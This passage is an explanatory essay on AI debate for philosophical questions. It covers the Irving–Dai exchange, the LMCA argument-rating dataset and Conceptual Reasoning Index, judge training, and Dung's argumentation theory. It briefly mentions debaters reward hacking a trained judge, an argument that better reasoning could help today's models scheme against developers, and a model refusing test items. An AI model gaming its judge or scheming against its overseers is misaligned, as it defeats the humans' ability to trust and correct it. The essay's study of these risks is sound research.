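The choice of μ matters. Suppose one in a thousand of the questions people ordinarily face involves a tiny chance of a vast benefit, and people get all of these wrong but everything else right. Their error rate is then 0.1%, within a limit of 1%. But trained debaters might steer the judge to such questions half the time, and half of the judge's answers would then be wrong. If the limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can overrule the judge on every question of this type, so Alice cannot win with an argument that rests on one. If the limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, Bob can overrule only a fiftieth of the judge's errors.

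Measuring people's error rate on ordinary questions is therefore safer, but nobody knows exactly what mix of questions people ordinarily face. By contrast, the developer can find out which questions come up in debates by running the debaters. Either way, the claim that people are wrong at most a fraction ε of the time remains an assumption.

Bob's rule must also cover every question that might arise, so he could never write it out in full. Irving suggests making a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff says whether to overrule the judge, and the developer then resets him so that he cannot adapt his rule to the debate. To check that Cliff doesn't overrule too much, the developer asks him about a sample of questions from μ. Irving acknowledges that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which might be very hard.

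A reader of the post suggested that Bob's power might block too many true answers. The reader imagined replacing the human judge with an infallible oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers are relevant, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice could then establish only what she could have proved without the oracle. The reader wasn't sure how closely this resembles a debate with a human judge. But if only a few human judgements bear on a moral question, Bob might be able to overrule them all, including the correct ones.

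### Working within a theory's limits

Irving thinks debate can be useful without a complete philosophy. He compares decision theory and Solomonoff induction to Newtonian physics, regarding them as partial successes. When Dai asked whether such theories were good enough to build into an AI, Irving explained how they might be.

Suppose AI systems have discovered a better theory that debate cannot teach to the judge. People may still know the range in which their own theory has been tested, as they did with Newton's, which had passed tests only at certain speeds and sizes. Debate would be used to answer questions inside that range, but not any that a debater showed to be outside it.

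Irving calls the result a capability cap, because the AI knows the better theory but people cannot use it. In the hospital board example, a debater might have worked out the correct way to weigh tiny chances of saving a trillion people. The judge couldn't verify that reasoning, so the debate would help with waiting lists but produce no verdict on Bob's gamble.

Physicists found some of the limits of Newton's theory before they had a replacement. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit the theory, and Einstein explained the mismatch in 1915. Irving thinks philosophy is in a similar position, since people know of specific games in which older decision theories fail, but none of the several proposed replacements is a clear winner.

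One such game is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put £1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing £1,000. On one standard theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is inside them. People who take both usually leave with £1,000, while those who take only the closed box usually leave with £1 million. But many philosophers think taking both is correct and don't regard the game as a failure of the theory. Unlike the astronomers, who agreed about where Mercury was, philosophers often disagree about whether they have reached a theory's limits.

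In a related objection, Dai says that people can see that a theory gives wrong answers to some questions but cannot formally describe the range in which it is right. He expects the result would be disastrous if debate used Newton's theory in place of human judgement on questions about physics, or if the human judges were bad at physics and at questions about how to do science. He expects this especially if the AI had adversaries who could exploit its errors.

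Even a system that recognised its limits might lose to competitors. If one company's AI declines to answer whenever a decision depends on a disputed principle, and a rival's AI answers everything, customers may prefer the rival. An AI that understood the better theory might also outmanoeuvre one that couldn't use it. Irving agrees that the capability cap is acceptable only if success does not require the better theory, and he thinks there is a reasonable chance of this. Dai is less hopeful, and argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make a good outcome hard to reach.

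### Whether there is any truth to find

The commenter Martín Soto separates questions that take a lot of computation from those with no ground truth, such as ethics and decision theory. Soto expects heavy computation to cause trouble in technical subjects before it does in philosophy, and hopes the same solutions will work for both. Where there is no ground truth, people have to weigh their intuitions against each other and decide what they want.

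A standard puzzle in decision theory illustrates Soto's point. Someone who can reliably predict your behaviour tosses a coin. If it lands heads, you receive £10,000, but only if the predictor expected you to pay £100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays was worth £4,950 on average, but now paying only costs you £100. Soto thinks no hidden fact determines whether you should act on your beliefs from before the toss or after it, so two people could understand the puzzle perfectly and still choose differently.

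On this view, a debate about such a question cannot give a false verdict, so Dai's examples don't show that debate fails to find the truth. Soto still shares Dai's fear that humanity could lose most of the value of the future by choosing a bad form of moral deliberation, but sees this as a separate problem from making debate work.

The two problems are harder to separate in practice. A hospital that trains an AI on the verdicts of one-hour debates has chosen a form of deliberation, even if unintentionally. Path dependence could do harm even if ethics has no independent truth, because the AI might learn principles that the board would have rejected had it heard the same arguments in a different order.

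Soto's two categories also leave out questions that may have a true answer but no agreed method for finding it. Whether GPT-5 is conscious doesn't seem to depend on what people want, and nobody knows of a computation that would settle it. Ethical questions may be of this kind too. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that a good alignment researcher today should be uncertain about the nature of values, including whether objective morality exists. A researcher who is uncertain about this can't dismiss Dai's objection by saying that ethics has no truth to find.

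### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Irving and Dai disagree about several matters of fact, including how well people judge unfamiliar questions, whether people can undo philosophical mistakes, and whether they can recognise a theory's limits in time. Irving thinks Dai's worries are less likely to prove decisive than Dai does, but he does not put the probability very low. Experiments could narrow some of these differences, for example by changing the order in which judges hear the same arguments. Whether cautious AI systems would lose to less cautious ones is also a factual question, but harder to test in advance.

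Dai and Irving could agree on all of these probabilities and still disagree about whether to use debate. Dai thinks a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste most of what the future could contain, whereas people can probably recover from bad economic policies. Irving is more willing to work with imperfect theories, and wants to use debate where it helps on other problems even if the hard philosophical ones remain unsolved.

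The choice of ε involves the same kind of judgement. Asked how to set it, Irving suggested raising it until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly. This gives Bob as much power to overrule the judge as he can have while the system remains useful, but that may not be enough to make the system safe. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the system becomes useless when ε is above 1%, the developer has to decide whether to run it with too little protection.

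Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to settings where a few mistakes can do only a little damage. A mistaken moral principle may do more, because it could affect every decision the AI applies it to. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on the alternative. A developer who expects rivals to keep developing AI will compare debate with less careful ways of training it. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, instead compares such plans with a pause in AI development that might last for decades, because he doubts that people can solve problems like the nature of consciousness any sooner.

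## The case for judging arguments instead of conclusions

Dai and Irving disagree about how far anyone can trust the verdict of a debate on a philosophical question. Cooper and colleagues propose asking people to judge individual arguments instead. Someone may have no reliable way to decide whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but can often tell whether a particular objection to it is any good. A debate could then help with a conceptual question if the judge assessed the arguments well, even though nobody could check the final answer.

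The proposal rests on two theses. The first is that people can evaluate arguments on conceptual questions and disagree less about arguments than about conclusions. The second is that evaluating arguments helps people move towards the right conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and their co-authors have gathered a good deal of evidence on the first thesis and very little on the second.

### Agreeing on an objection but not on the theory

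Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob looks for objections. He could describe the trolley problem. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not pushing someone in front of it to save the five. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so something besides the consequences seems to matter. Bob could instead argue that utilitarianism breaks down when welfare is infinite. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, saving one more life doesn't raise the total.

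Cooper and colleagues think people can agree on a lot about these objections, whatever they think of utilitarianism. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't already dealt with them. The trolley objection is more central because it challenges the idea that only consequences matter, but it always depends on an appeal to intuition, so the infinity objection is easier to make rigorous.

How strong Bob's objection is also depends on what Alice has said. If she claimed only that utilitarianism works for finite populations, the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant. If she has explained why she accepts the counterintuitive result in trolley cases, Bob has to do more than call it counterintuitive. Cooper and colleagues therefore expect people to find an argument easier to judge when they see it alongside existing arguments. A debate transcript provides some of that context.

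The first thesis is hard to justify in theory, as its proponents admit, so they offer an observation instead. Philosophers have settled few of their major debates, yet both sides often regard the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. But people can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about how strong it is. Two philosophers may both teach the trolley problem, one as a refutation of utilitarianism and the other as a lesson in resisting intuition. Testing the thesis properly requires people to rate the strength of particular arguments numerically and compare their ratings.

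### Seven ratings for one critique

Cooper and colleagues collected texts that each defend a position, along with critiques of those texts. Experts rated every critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Rating | What the expert asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
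| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings. Suppose Alice says that waiting times will fall if the hospital either opens a new ward or hires more surgeons. She gives each an independent 50% chance, so she is 75% confident that waiting times will fall. If Bob showed that the ward will never open, her confidence should drop to 50%, which is a third lower, so an attack on the ward claim has a centrality of about a third. If Bob shows only that the ward is half as likely to open as Alice thought, his critique has a strength of 0.5.

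Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. A product of 0.25 means that someone who began fully convinced should now be 75% confident. Cooper and colleagues use the product because experts often can't say which of the two numbers should be low, and the product is low in either case. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an essential requirement, but the requirement isn't essential. The critique is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting is good, and strong but not central if its target is the claim that approval voting meets the requirement.

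Two experts can rate a critique's centrality and strength differently but nearly agree on the product of the two ratings. One critique in the dataset is that approval voting still makes people vote strategically. One expert gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are about 0.34 and 0.32, and both experts gave the critique 0.35 overall.

The overall rating starts from the product, and experts then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Several rules focus the experts on merit. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" gets no credit for strength as a critique of dualism, because it gives no reason to think dualism is false. Adding a mistaken example to a sound objection lowers its correctness rating but usually not its strength rating. Experts must rate an objection they already knew as if they were seeing it for the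 first time.

### A bad objection to a bad argument

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be the case from purely factual premises. One text in the dataset purports to do it, in roughly these steps:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, in other words that he ought to.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry her.

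One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could still accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is about the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, so the premise implies a moral claim. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

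Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique a score of 0.9. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the premise describes a belief, which defeats the critique, but it then ignored this and concluded that the content of the belief brings a hidden moral claim into the premise. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

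Both critiques conclude that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought". An answer key that recorded only this conclusion would give a judge full marks for accepting either one. Accepting the faulty critique would matter in a different debate, such as the hospital board's. A survey could establish that "most patients believe we ought to fund treatment", but a judge who reasoned like Claude Opus 4 might dismiss that fact as a moral assumption.

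### How closely models match the experts

The first version of the dataset had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, typically spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short critique. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some on which their best AI judges disagreed and some that those judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly.

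The overall ratings averaged a little over 0.3, and a model that gave every critique that average rating would have beaten all but a few leading models on mean squared error, a standard measure. Cooper and colleagues therefore also checked whether a model ranked critiques of the same position correctly. If an expert rates two critiques 0.8 and 0.3 and the model reverses them, its loss is 0.5. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a loss of just 0.02, since such a small gap may be noise. The loss for a tie is half that for a reversal. GPT-5 did best on this measure, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

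Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, but turning it on barely helped. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and the differences were generally small compared with the margins of error. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning whether or not the mode was on, so the comparison doesn't show that models judge arguments as well without any reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train the thinking mode mainly on mathematics and coding, where they can check answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over. If that is right, judges that improve through practice on debates with known answers may not improve much on philosophical ones.

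Experts agreed with each other more than models agreed with them. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall rating. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's average gap from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208.

They also ran a closer test on 52 critiques. Four experts rated all of them without seeing one another's ratings, and two more rated some. The group then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On the critiques that all six had rated, each expert's final ratings were within 0.065 of the group's average. Their initial ratings had been between 0.064 and 0.149 away from it, and GPT-5's were 0.153 away. This comparison slightly favors the experts,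 because the average included their ratings but not GPT-5's.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), with 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Uniform harshness doesn't lower a model's score, as long as its ratings rise and fall with the experts'.

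Because the experts' own ratings contain noise, Cooper and colleagues estimate from the level of agreement between experts that even a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85, not 100. The dataset also can't be used to show that a model judges arguments better than the experts. Such a model would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong, and those losses would look the same as ordinary mistakes.

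LMCA can also test how well models argue. One model writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing arguments against the same position. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate. A debate judge needs a similar method, because experts haven't rated most of the arguments the judge hears.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

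LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which scores how well a model reasons about conceptual questions. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent. The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, about situations such as predicting the behaviour of one's own copies. According to Epoch AI, these questions have objectively correct answers. The index excludes another 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, so a high score on the decision theory part is not evidence that a model favours the right decision theory.

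A perfect score is realistic on the two smaller parts, so the index's estimated ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (margin of error 2.1). Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, which leaves little room for improvement on them.

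Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other tests but scored below Claude Opus 5 on the index, even though the researchers used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused. This suggests that general ability only imperfectly predicts how well a model handles arguments, at least among the strongest models.

### Training a judge on the ratings

A developer who wanted to use debate on conceptual questions could try to train a judge on the experts' ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does this with Qwen 3.6-27B and compares it with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. The judge assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. Training shifted the probabilities towards the expert's rating.

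The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five ways, and the judge ranked the test critiques better after training every time. Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the judge's ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 when the researchers made four times as many passes through the data. Both runs used fewer than 350 critiques, so a few hundred expert ratings can make a large difference.

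Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. In one test set, an expert rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or less. The untrained model gave them 0.72 on average and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or above. It rated only 10% of the equally bad human-written critiques that highly. The trained judge rated none in either group that highly.

The untrained model may have scored fluent, confident writing as good argument. But Cooper and colleagues chose some of the model-written critiques because other AI judges overrated them, which could also explain part of the difference.

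More troublingly, the trained judge may have learned to recognise who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could score well by noticing style and length. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) avoids part of this problem by leaving out the model-written critiques and scoring models on 747 human-written ones from the dataset, although a critique's length could still partly reveal its quality.

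To find out whether their judge relied on the critiques' wording, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions. The ratings hardly changed, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the original model. When they translated the critiques into Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five divisions. Longer training on one division improved the judge's results in both Mandarin and English, so it may have needed more training.

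The rewriting test makes it unlikely that the judge had memorised the experts' phrasing, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't rule out cues that survive rewording. A long critique with a concrete example will probably keep its length and example when rewritten. A harder test would keep a critique's style and length but change one step so that the argument fails. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument come close. They open with the same sentence but attack different premises, and only one of them works.

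The researchers suggest training other models to produce arguments that the judge rates highly, which is very close to the plan Dai warned against in 2019. They expect reward hacking to be a major problem. The 58 bad critiques test only part of this danger, because nobody had optimised them to fool this judge.

People also disagree about whether better conceptual reasoning in AI is desirable at all. Cooper and the other creators of the index want AI to help reduce the risks from advanced AI, partly because nobody can experiment on systems more capable than any human before they exist. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) replies that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is much of what stops them from scheming against their developers. If so, a method that trains better debate judges could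 also make the debaters more dangerous.

### Whose judgement the ratings record

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA, so at least two-thirds of the ratings are Cooper's. Nobody else rated many of these arguments, so a model's score on them depends on whether it agrees with Cooper. Any habit of Cooper's, such as giving little weight to appeals to intuition, would become part of the standard and of any judge trained on it.

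One critique in the first dataset shows how this could happen. It is an objection to the view that only interference by others can make people less free, and that poverty therefore doesn't. Its example is two people who can't walk, one born without legs and one whose government removed their legs at birth. It seems odd to say that only the second person is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three other experts gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. This was one of three large disagreements that remained after the group's long discussions, and it was about how compelling the example is.

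Judging an argument of this kind is hard to separate from judging its conclusion. A person who finds the example compelling will probably also think poverty limits freedom. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but say it caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant did. They add that other raters might have produced different results.

The best evidence for their first thesis would come from raters who disagree about the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues mention one critique whose strength the experts largely agreed on, as the thesis predicts, despite holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. Since this is only one case, a further test could have committed utilitarians and committed opponents of utilitarianism rate the same hundred critiques. If the ratings divided by camp, belief bias would explain them better than merit would.

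Even close agreement between opponents would not prove that the ratings are right. Astrologers who make different predictions might agree on which readings of a horoscope are skilful. The experts behind LMCA discussed reasons at length and changed their minds when someone noticed a point they had missed, which is some reason to trust them more than the astrologers. But they probably had similar training and argue in similar ways, and if Dai is right about path dependence, they could share mistakes that no discussion among themselves would expose.

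### From good arguments to a right answer

Even if the ratings were as good as possible, the hospital board would still have to decide where the money goes. Cooper and colleagues' second thesis is that evaluating arguments leads to progress on conclusions, but their only support for it is that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments. This describes how people reason without showing that the method works, since astrologers also reach their conclusions by considering arguments.

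One difficulty is that the experts rate each critique separately. Suppose two critiques of the plan to fund research each have a product of 0.5, so that either one should halve the confidence of a board member who began fully convinced. If the critiques are independent, the two together should leave the member 25% confident. If the second only rewords the first, they should leave the member 50% confident. The ratings are the same in both cases, so a debater could exploit them by making one good point in five different ways.

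The board may also learn little about the conclusion from a successful critique. The second critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument refutes it, but someone else might still derive "ought" from "is". Under the rubric, refuting an argument removes only the support that the argument gave. To know what to believe afterwards, a person needs to know how plausible the conclusion was to begin with, and people disagree about that too on conceptual questions.

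Choosing between theories also requires a comparison. Utilitarianism conflicts with intuition in trolley cases. A theory that forbids all lying implies that you may not lie to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding. If both objections deserve a rating of 0.5, the ratings give no reason to prefer either theory. The rubric may even favour vague positions, because when a text has two equally plausible meanings, a critique that refutes only one of them receives a very low rating. That is a fair way to rate critiques, but debaters could learn to avoid criticism by being vague.

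The two theses are also in tension. The evidence for the first is that people can agree on the merit of arguments while disagreeing about the conclusion. But if two people rate every argument the same and still reach opposite conclusions, something other than the ratings must explain the difference, and it may be that they start from different assumptions or weigh the same objections differently. The more often this happens, the less a judge's skill at rating arguments will help settle the question.

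Philosophers sometimes change their conclusions because of an argument. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers gave up that definition, though they have not agreed on a replacement. Evaluating critiques may therefore be better for eliminating answers than for choosing among the rest. That would still help a hospital board choose among six options if three of them rest on a mistake.

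Recording how arguments depend on one another could reduce the double counting. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura, which uses AI to develop arguments and objections and build an overall answer to a philosophical question. It records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so people can object to that claim on its own. A reader could then see that five objections all depend on one premise. Someone would still need a rule for turning the record into an answer, whether a formal rule about which arguments can stand together or a way of assigning probabilities.

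If the developer rewarded debaters for the ratings their critiques received, and the hospital board used the system only to find good objections to its own plans, the developer would need only the first thesis. If the board also asked the system where the money should go, the developer would need the second thesis too.

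## Whether surviving every objection makes a claim true

Once a hospital board has collected the arguments for and against a plan, it needs a rule for deciding which to accept. Dung (1995) proposed the best-known rule of this kind in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, and summed it up with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." Roughly, you should accept an argument if you can answer every objection to it using other arguments you accept.

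AI debate relies on a similar idea, because a debater who can answer every objection the opponent raises should win. An overseer can rely on the verdict only if winning this way is connected with being right. Dung's theory is precise enough for us to work out what that connection requires.

### Arguments and attacks

Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair, AF = (AR, attacks). AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" is a list of which argument is an objection to which. The framework includes no other information about the arguments, such as whether their premises are true.

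Suppose Alice and Bob are debating utilitarianism:

- **A** (Alice): Only welfare matters in itself, so utilitarianism is the best moral theory.
- **B** (Bob): Utilitarianism would let a surgeon kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. That is wrong, so the theory is mistaken.
- **C** (Alice): It would not allow this, because people would hear about the killing and avoid hospitals, and more of them would die.
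- **D** (Bob): The surgeon could keep the killing secret, and then nobody would avoid hospitals.

D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. Dung uses the following terms to work out which arguments a person can accept together.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| S is conflict-free | No argument in the set S attacks any argument in S |
| S defends X | For every argument that attacks X, some argument in S attacks that attacker |
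| S is admissible | S is conflict-free and defends all its members |
| S is a preferred extension | S is admissible, and no larger admissible set contains it |
| S is a stable extension | S is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside S |
| S is the grounded extension | S is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends |

For example, the set {B, D} is admissible. Nothing attacks D, and D defends B by attacking C. The set {A, C} is conflict-free but not admissible, because neither A nor C attacks D.

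### How one missing argument reverses the verdict

The grounded extension is the most cautious of the three. To compute it, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Start with the empty set and keep applying F until nothing changes:

1. F(∅) = {D}, because D is the only argument that nothing attacks.
2. F({D}) = {B, D}, because D attacks the only argument that attacks B.
3. F({B, D}) = {B, D}, so the process stops.

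The grounded extension is {B, D}, so a judge who followed the rule would not accept Alice's argument for utilitarianism. When a finite framework has no loops of attacks, as here, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

Now suppose Bob never thinks of the secret killing, so D is missing. Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. C defends A against B, so F({C}) = {A, C}, and the process stops there. The judge now accepts A and rejects B because Bob didn't think of D, even though nothing about utilitarianism or surgeons has changed.

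Alice could reverse the verdict again by finding an objection to D, for example that nobody could be sure of keeping a killing secret. In a single chain like this one, A is acceptable only when the debaters have found an odd number of arguments so far, so each new argument reverses the verdict. Real debates branch, so a new objection often doesn't change the verdict. But a judge can't tell from the transcript alone whether the next one would.

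### When two arguments attack each other

Bob's objection about the surgeon relies on the intuition that the killing would be wrong. Suppose the debaters go on to argue about how far to trust intuitions like this:

- **E** (Bob): Firm intuitions about particular cases are better evidence than any moral theory.
- **F** (Alice): A well-supported moral theory is better evidence than intuitions, which may be prejudices.

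E and F attack each other, and F also attacks B. The grounded extension is now just {D}. It can't contain B, because only E could defend B against F, and E and F block each other. It can't contain A either, because only C or F could defend A. The cautious verdict is to accept neither Alice's argument for utilitarianism nor Bob's argument against it.

The framework has two preferred extensions, {B, D, E} and {A, D, F}. Each is a consistent position that can answer every objection in the framework, and both are stable. Dung gives a smaller example about Richard Nixon. As a Republican he was presumably not a pacifist, but as a Quaker he presumably was. Here the grounded extension is empty, and each of the two arguments is a preferred extension on its own.

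In the utilitarianism debate, the calculation shows that resolving the dispute depends on how much weight intuitions deserve, but it gives no reason to prefer either answer. A judge who has to pick a winner also needs a rule for which side loses when the arguments are balanced.

Sometimes a judge can reach a conclusion without settling such a dispute. Suppose a utilitarian argument and a Kantian argument attack each other, but both attack the claim that researchers may hurt animals for no reason, and that claim is the only objection to giving laboratory animals painkillers. The argument for painkillers is then in both preferred extensions, although the grounded extension is empty. Dung notes that the arguments shared by all preferred extensions can differ from the grounded extension. So a board that doesn't know which moral theory is right might still act on conclusions that both theories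 support.

Dung's rules can also leave nothing to accept. The argument "People often reason badly, so you should reject every argument" attacks itself. If it is the only argument in the framework, the only preferred extension is the empty set, and there is no stable extension.

### The argument game

A judge can find out whether an argument is in the grounded extension by watching two players argue about it. The proponent states the argument, and the opponent replies with any argument that attacks it. The proponent then attacks that reply, and they continue taking turns. The proponent wins if the opponent runs out of replies. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) defines a strategy for the proponent as a choice of one reply to each argument the opponent might play. A strategy is winning if every possible exchange under it ends with the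 opponent unable to answer.

In a finite framework, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension. Each argument in the extension enters it at a particular step. In the original chain, D enters at step 1 and B at step 2. Whenever the opponent attacks an argument in the extension, the proponent can reply with one that entered at an earlier step. The step numbers keep falling, so the proponent eventually plays an argument that nothing attacks.

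If the starting argument is outside the grounded extension, some attack on it has no answer inside the extension. The opponent plays that attack. Any reply the proponent makes is also outside the extension, so the opponent can do the same again. The proponent either runs out of replies or has to keep replying forever.

The game about A goes on forever once the framework includes E and F. Alice plays A, Bob attacks it with B, and Alice replies with F. Bob plays E, Alice plays F again, and they keep repeating those two moves. Alice has no winning strategy in the strict sense, but she meets a weaker condition that Jha and colleagues describe. She can answer every attack, and neither player ever uses an argument the other has used. This is enough to show that A is in at least one preferred extension.

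The strict game is much like the debates about evacuation plans, in which Alice wins if she has a good answer to every fault Bob can name. But the argument game differs from AI debate in ways that affect what a win shows.

The game starts with a complete list of arguments and attacks. In AI debate, however, the debaters have to come up with the arguments, and the judge decides whether an objection succeeds. If they already had such a list, they wouldn't need a debate, because a computer could find the grounded extension by applying F at most once per argument, plus a final check.

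The opponent in the argument game also doesn't have to defend an answer. If the exchange never ends, the proponent has failed to establish the argument. In AI debate, both sides usually defend an answer and the judge has to choose, so a debate may produce a winner even on a question that the framework leaves open. AI debates also stop after a fixed number of turns. If Alice and Bob's debate ended after C, Alice would win, even though D would have defeated her.

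### When winning means being right

Even perfect play shows only that an argument is acceptable given the other arguments in the framework. As Pecher (2026) points out in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, acceptability in Dung's theory depends on whether an argument survives attacks, not on whether it is true. Dung's framework, unlike Kovařík and Carey's debate model, has no measure of how far an answer is from the truth, so linking acceptability to truth requires further assumptions.

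Two assumptions would be enough. Call an argument sound if its premises are true and they establish its conclusion.

1. No sound argument attacks another sound argument.
2. Every unsound argument in the framework has a sound argument attacking it.

The set of all sound arguments is conflict-free by the first assumption and attacks every argument outside it by the second, so it is a stable extension. Every stable extension contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set with this property, so it lies inside the set of sound arguments. A proponent with a winning strategy must therefore be defending a sound argument with a true conclusion.

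The reverse doesn't always hold, because a sound argument could be stuck in a loop with an unsound one, as E and F might be, and the proponent could not win with it. But if the framework is finite and has no loops, the proponent can win with every sound argument and no others.

The first assumption fails if a judge counts irrelevant points as refutations. For example, Bob might truthfully say that Alice's plan to treat more patients does nothing about parking. If the judge treats this as a successful attack, Alice's sound argument may lose to another sound argument. It can be hard to say which attacks should count. According to Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, some argumentation theorists hold that outside mathematics, the validity of an argument depends on context and procedure, and that its persuasive force matters more than its form. If an attack succeeds whenever it persuades the judge,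 the list of successful attacks will reflect the judge's biases.

The second assumption is harder to meet. In the surgeon example, suppose B and D are sound and A and C are not. With all four arguments present, both assumptions hold and the rule gives the right verdict. Without D, there is no sound objection to C, so Alice can win with the unsound A.

Surviving every objection shows that a claim is true only if, for every bad argument a debater might use, a good objection exists, the opponent can find it, and the judge recognises it. This condition is essentially a precise version of the optimists' claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In mathematics, a false step in a fully written proof breaks a rule that someone can point to. Nobody has shown anything similar for arguments about consciousness or how much future lives matter.

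If ethics has no truth beyond what careful deliberation would endorse, someone could define the right answer as the one that would survive every objection anyone could raise. Even then, surviving the objections raised in one debate would only be evidence that an answer would survive the rest.

### Simulated debates about known truths

Debate might still tend to move people towards the truth when these strict assumptions hold only in part. In *Debate Dynamics*, Betz (2013) used computer simulations of debates to study whether argument overcomes disagreement and whether it brings opponents closer to the truth.

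In the simulations, a position assigns "true" or "false" to every proposition under discussion. With three propositions there are 2³ = 8 possible positions. Suppose the hospital board is discussing these:

- **p**: Deaths in twenty years matter as much as deaths today.
- **q**: The board should fund research.
- **r**: The board should hold its meetings in public.

The argument "p, therefore q" rules out the two positions in which p is true and q is false, leaving six. A debater who held one of those two positions moves to the remaining one that requires changing the fewest beliefs.

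Inferential density measures how far the arguments have narrowed the options. If σ positions remain out of 2ⁿ, the density is 1 − log₂(σ)/n. It is 0 before anyone has argued, about 0.14 after this one argument, and 1 when only one position is left.

More argument doesn't steadily produce more agreement. In the simplest simulations, computer-generated debaters had no background knowledge and introduced arguments at random. Pairs who agreed on more than 80% of the propositions at a density of 0.4 drifted apart until the density reached 0.5 to 0.6, and then came together. If real debates behave like this, stopping one early could leave people further apart than letting it continue.

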